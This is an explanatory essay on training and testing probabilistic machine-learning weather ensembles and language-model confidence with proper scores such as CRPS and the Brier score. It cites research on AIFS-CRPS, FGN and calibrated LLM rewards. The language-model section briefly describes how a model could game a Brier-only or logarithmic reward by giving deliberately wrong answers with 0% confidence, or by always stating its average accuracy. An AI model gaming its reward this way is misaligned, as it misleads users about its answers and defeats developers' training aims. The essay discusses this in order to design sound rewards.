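The CRPS and the error of the mean both improved at every lead time, although training covered only two days. The lower error of the mean shows that the model improved more than its spread. The CRPS improved by about twice as much in percentage terms. If all the errors had shrunk in proportion, the two percentages would be similar, so the spread or shape of the distribution probably improved too. Comparing the ratio of spread to error before and after training would show this more directly.

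The tuned model's CRPS was 7% worse than GenCast's on day 5 and within 1% of it on day 15. The model runs about 18 times faster than GenCast.

*Xaurora* (2026) describes similar fine-tuning of a generative weather model whose ensembles had too little spread. Fine-tuning on the fair CRPS generally improved its forecasts and took 42 hours on 16 GPUs.

### Training on the CRPS from the start

Some developers skip imitation and train the whole model on the CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model from ECMWF. The developers feed random noise into the network, run two or four ensemble members from the same starting state, and score them together. Training starts with single six-hour steps and gradually extends to three-day forecasts.

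Lang and colleagues first had to deal with a weakness of the fair CRPS, which gives two members a perfect score if one of them is right, however wrong the other is. This is harmless on average, but they worried that it would cause trouble in training, where computers store numbers with low precision. They therefore mixed 95% fair CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS. With two members, this reduces the weight on the distance between them by 2.5%. In the storm example, the best forecast would fall only from 30% to 29.5%.

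Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was 5 to 20% better for most variables in the main weather-producing layers of the atmosphere. Its maps also kept their detail for the whole forecast, while maps from a version trained on squared error became smoother.

An early version had the opposite fault. After about 12 days, pressure contours that should have been smooth became wiggly. The network predicted the change over each six-hour step and added it to the previous map, so small errors in fine detail built up. Lang and colleagues fixed this by coarsening the previous map before adding the change.

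The finished model's spread was still too large for some variables outside the tropics, especially the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. The starting conditions probably caused this. All members began from the same state in training, but in use they began from the slightly different states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. Those states include perturbations meant to correct that ensemble's spread. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors, so it needs less of this correction, and calibration improved in first tests with adjusted perturbations. Training with a proper score therefore doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast if developers later change how the ensemble starts.

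Google DeepMind's FGN creates variety among ensemble members differently. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) draw 32 random numbers for each member at each six-hour step and use them to alter the whole network. They train four such networks separately, each on the fair CRPS of two members, and take 14 members from each.

On forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's for 99.9% of combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. For the variables shown, FGN's ratio of spread to error stayed close to 1 throughout the 15 days. In the first week it was slightly better than GenCast's already good ratio.

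Some of FGN's forecasts of humidity at high altitude contain faint honeycomb patterns, which match the mesh on which the network does its calculations. The average power spectra barely show them. Alet and colleagues suspect that using 32 random numbers may tie neighbouring places together too strongly.

### Patterns that point-by-point scores miss

CRPS scores both models at each location separately, so a good score doesn't guarantee coherent maps. FGN's maps are mostly coherent, probably because of the network's design. Each forecast step contains 87 million values, but for a given starting state they can vary in only 32 independent ways. The easiest way for the network to get the right range at every location may be to vary the values together, as real weather does. Developers who tune a different network on the same score therefore can't count on coherent maps.

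Scoring the total over several cells can reveal incoherent maps. In the example of a storm that hits either cell 4 or cell 7, the total over the two cells is always 10. The honest ensemble always predicts a total of 10, so its CRPS for the total is 0. The ensemble that treats the cells independently predicts totals of 0, 10 and 20, and its CRPS is 1.25.

Alet and colleagues made the same kind of check by averaging FGN's forecasts over areas 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN's CRPS for these averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's. They also scored wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted wind components, and found a 4.8% improvement.

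Developers can build this check into training. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) explains a multi-scale score, which smooths each map by different amounts and takes the differences between the smoothed versions. This separates broad patterns from fine ones, and the score treats each set as its own map. According to *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), adding this score to CRPS training made the variability of machine-learned forecasts more realistic. The score doesn't test every relation between places, so developers still need to check totals over river basins.

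### Scoring a language model's confidence

A language model can state its uncertainty as a number, so developers can reward the number with a proper score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

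p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p. It then earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, a model could gain from this strategy even when correctness is rewarded. It would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a score with a limited penalty.

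Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing, then tested it on similar questions and six other question sets.

| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
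| The same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less. The error on other questions was still large, at 0.21. The starting model's stated confidence was also very poorly calibrated, so the experiment shows that a proper score can create calibration, which is a different task from preserving it.

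The model still gives one answer, usually the most likely one. If a storm has a 70% chance of turning north, the model should always answer "north" and add "70%". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead rewards a model for sets of plausible answers, which is closer to rewarding an ensemble. Models trained this way found correct alternatives that ordinarily trained models missed, but their first choice was less accurate than that of models trained to give single answers.

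### Long answers

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues that a reward based on the Brier score gives "weak and brittle" signals for long answers. A biography may contain dozens of claims, each with its own confidence. Two drafts will usually make different claims, so the difference between their rewards mostly reflects which draft has more correct claims, and shows little about whether the confidence fits them. When Liu and Wang rewarded correctness and confidence together, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9.

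Their alternative first uses DPO on pairs of drafts that make the same claims with different confidence, so the preference can depend only on confidence. They then reward correct claims in a separate stage that doesn't change the confidence. The table compares this method with the best-tuned version of the combined reward on one benchmark.

| Method | Correct claims | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
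| Before either method | 78.1% | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward | 83.9% | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Separate stages | 84.4% | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Training in separate stages made confidence better at distinguishing right claims from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, but the combined reward gave a better Brier score. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because a model can get a good Brier score by always stating its average accuracy. That is a fair concern, but stating 84% for every claim would have scored about 0.13, far better than either method, so neither had solved the problem of calibration.

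Their objection applies less to weather ensembles. All members forecast the same quantities for the same date, so their rewards are comparable. But a single reward for a map with thousands of values can still be too noisy to show which parts of the map raised or lowered it.

### Calibration on unfamiliar subjects

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 related experimental results and outputs a probability that a further experiment supports the hypothesis. The hypotheses cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

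GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from assigning every hypothesis a 50% probability, because their probabilities were too low overall.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on proper scores. One version, which output a number instead of text, reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. Versions that wrote the probability as text were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.032 against 0.066, but worse at ranking. So training on a proper score can improve both calibration and the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

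When Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed roughly calibrated, but it had not learned which hypotheses in the new field were likely. It kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score.

Even the transfer of calibration may partly come from how Igoe and colleagues built the test. Exactly half the hypotheses in each field were true, which they acknowledge could explain the result. A model that had learned to keep its average prediction near 50% would look calibrated in all three fields, but it could fail badly on floods, which happen on perhaps one day in a thousand.

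### A separate output for probabilities

Developers can also keep the tuned maps as they are and take the probabilities from another output, as FitzRoy's users can with its probability decoder. This keeps the reward from distorting the probabilities, but users may then see contradictory forecasts. If the decoder gives a 30% chance of a flood and all 50 maps show a flood, users need an explanation that the maps are illustrations.

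Using a second model can also take a lot of compute. The one in Damani and colleagues' table was as large as the first, so training and use both required two large models.

A separate numerical output needs its own tests. Igoe and colleagues' numerical version had the best overall scores, but when given a new experimental result, it changed its probabilities about 2.4 times as much as the outcomes justified. The text version without written reasoning was much closer to the right amount.

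### Statistical recalibration

Weather services have long corrected ensembles by comparing past forecasts with what happened. One common method replaces the ensemble at each place with a bell curve whose centre and width come from a formula fitted to give the best CRPS on past cases.

This works well when tuning has distorted the probabilities consistently. In the example of judges who liked storm maps, the tuned model still ranked the days correctly by risk, so changing every 56% back to the original 30%, and correcting the other values in the same way, would completely undo the damage. Igoe and colleagues found that rescaling the probabilities of existing models brought their calibration close to that of the trained ones. Rescaling couldn't improve how the existing models ranked the hypotheses, and it required known outcomes.

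If tuning removes the differences between a model's forecasts, recalibration can't restore them. Suppose storms have a 60% chance of turning north on half the days and an 80% chance on the rest, and the tuned model always forecasts 100%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.30. Recalibration would change every forecast to 70% and lower the score to 0.21, but the calibrated original scored 0.20 because it gave different forecasts for the two kinds of day.

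Correcting each place separately also breaks up the maps. Ensemble copula coupling repairs them by keeping the members in their original order at each place, so the member with the most rain there still has the most after correction. But if tuning has made all the members put the storm in cell 4, their order contains no information about the alternative in cell 7.

Developers have to refit the correction after every change to the model, and each fit requires many past cases. Rare events provide few, so the correction is least dependable for the floods and storms that matter most.

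### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β limits the damage from a reward for single outputs, but it also limits the benefit. In the bell-curve example with a reward for accuracy, raising β from 2 to 10 increases the share of outcomes inside the 90% range from about 75% to 87%. However, tuning reduces the squared error of single members by only 8% when β is 10, compared with 25% when β is 2.

The KL penalty also preserves the original model's faults, so a radar ensemble with less than half the spread it needs would stay too narrow. Sener and colleagues add a small imitation term to the penalty. This term is a logarithmic score, so it pulls the model towards observed outcomes rather than towards the original model. It would correct some of the original model's faults, although the model would still be tuned to increase the main reward.

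### Human judgement as a veto

Developers can also ask meteorologists to mark only the maps that could not occur, such as speckled ones, instead of asking which forecast they prefer. In principle, removing those maps does not harm the probabilities.

People may reject weather that is merely unusual. If a model correctly gives extreme storms a 10% chance, and the judges wrongly reject a fifth of the maps that show them, the chance falls to 8.2%. Developers could measure this bias by mixing real radar maps in with the generated ones and checking whether judges reject real extreme storms more often than real light rain.

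A veto on single maps also can't detect an ensemble whose members are all plausible but nearly identical. The veto can help keep individual maps realistic, but the ensemble still needs its own score.

### A before-and-after test

Whatever method developers use, they should run the tuned and untuned models on the same dates, with the same starting conditions, number of ensemble members and sampling settings. The dates should come after all the data used for training and tuning. They should also include ordinary weather, since testing only on disasters would favour a model that exaggerates.

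| Measure | Sign of a problem after tuning |
|---|---|
| Fair CRPS, and Brier scores at several thresholds | The scores get worse |
| Error of the ensemble mean, and ratio of spread to error | The ratio moves further from 1 |
| Rank histogram | The U or dome shape becomes stronger |
| Reliability diagram at rare thresholds | Stated probabilities move further from observed frequencies |
| Power spectra of single members | Fine detail has too little energy (blur) or too much (noise) |
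| A measure absent from the reward | It gets worse while the rewarded score improves |

Developers already use parts of this test. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) evaluates its fine-tuned weather models with the CRPS, the error of the ensemble mean and the ratio of spread to error. With the help of spectra, Alet and colleagues found that one of their training runs had produced an unstable network, which they replaced. They used the ordinary CRPS to evaluate FGN because taking a fixed number of members from each of four networks breaks the fair score's assumption that members are independent.

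For a radar model tuned on where rain falls, total rain over river basins would be a good extra measure.

Checking calibration at rare thresholds requires a lot of data. If a model gives a 1% chance of heavy rain in each of 2,000 independent forecasts, about 20 events should follow, but anything from 11 to 29 would be unsurprising. A true frequency of 1.4% would therefore usually go undetected. Forecasts for neighbouring towns or consecutive days are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. To allow for this when testing their reward-tuned models, Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled the starting dates in 30-day blocks, using the same blocks for every model.

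The measures need reading together. The table shows two imaginary tuned models, with large ensembles and errors that follow bell curves.

| | Untuned | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the ensemble mean | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of spread to error | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error of single members | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| CRPS | 0.565 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Outcomes inside the 90% range | 88% | 81% | 81% |

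Tuning improved the individual ensemble members in both models but made both models more overconfident. Model A also predicts the weather better, so it is worth keeping. Widening its ensemble by a quarter would restore its calibration and lower its CRPS to 0.519. In Model B, tuning only moved the members closer together, so widening the ensemble again would undo all of the improvement.
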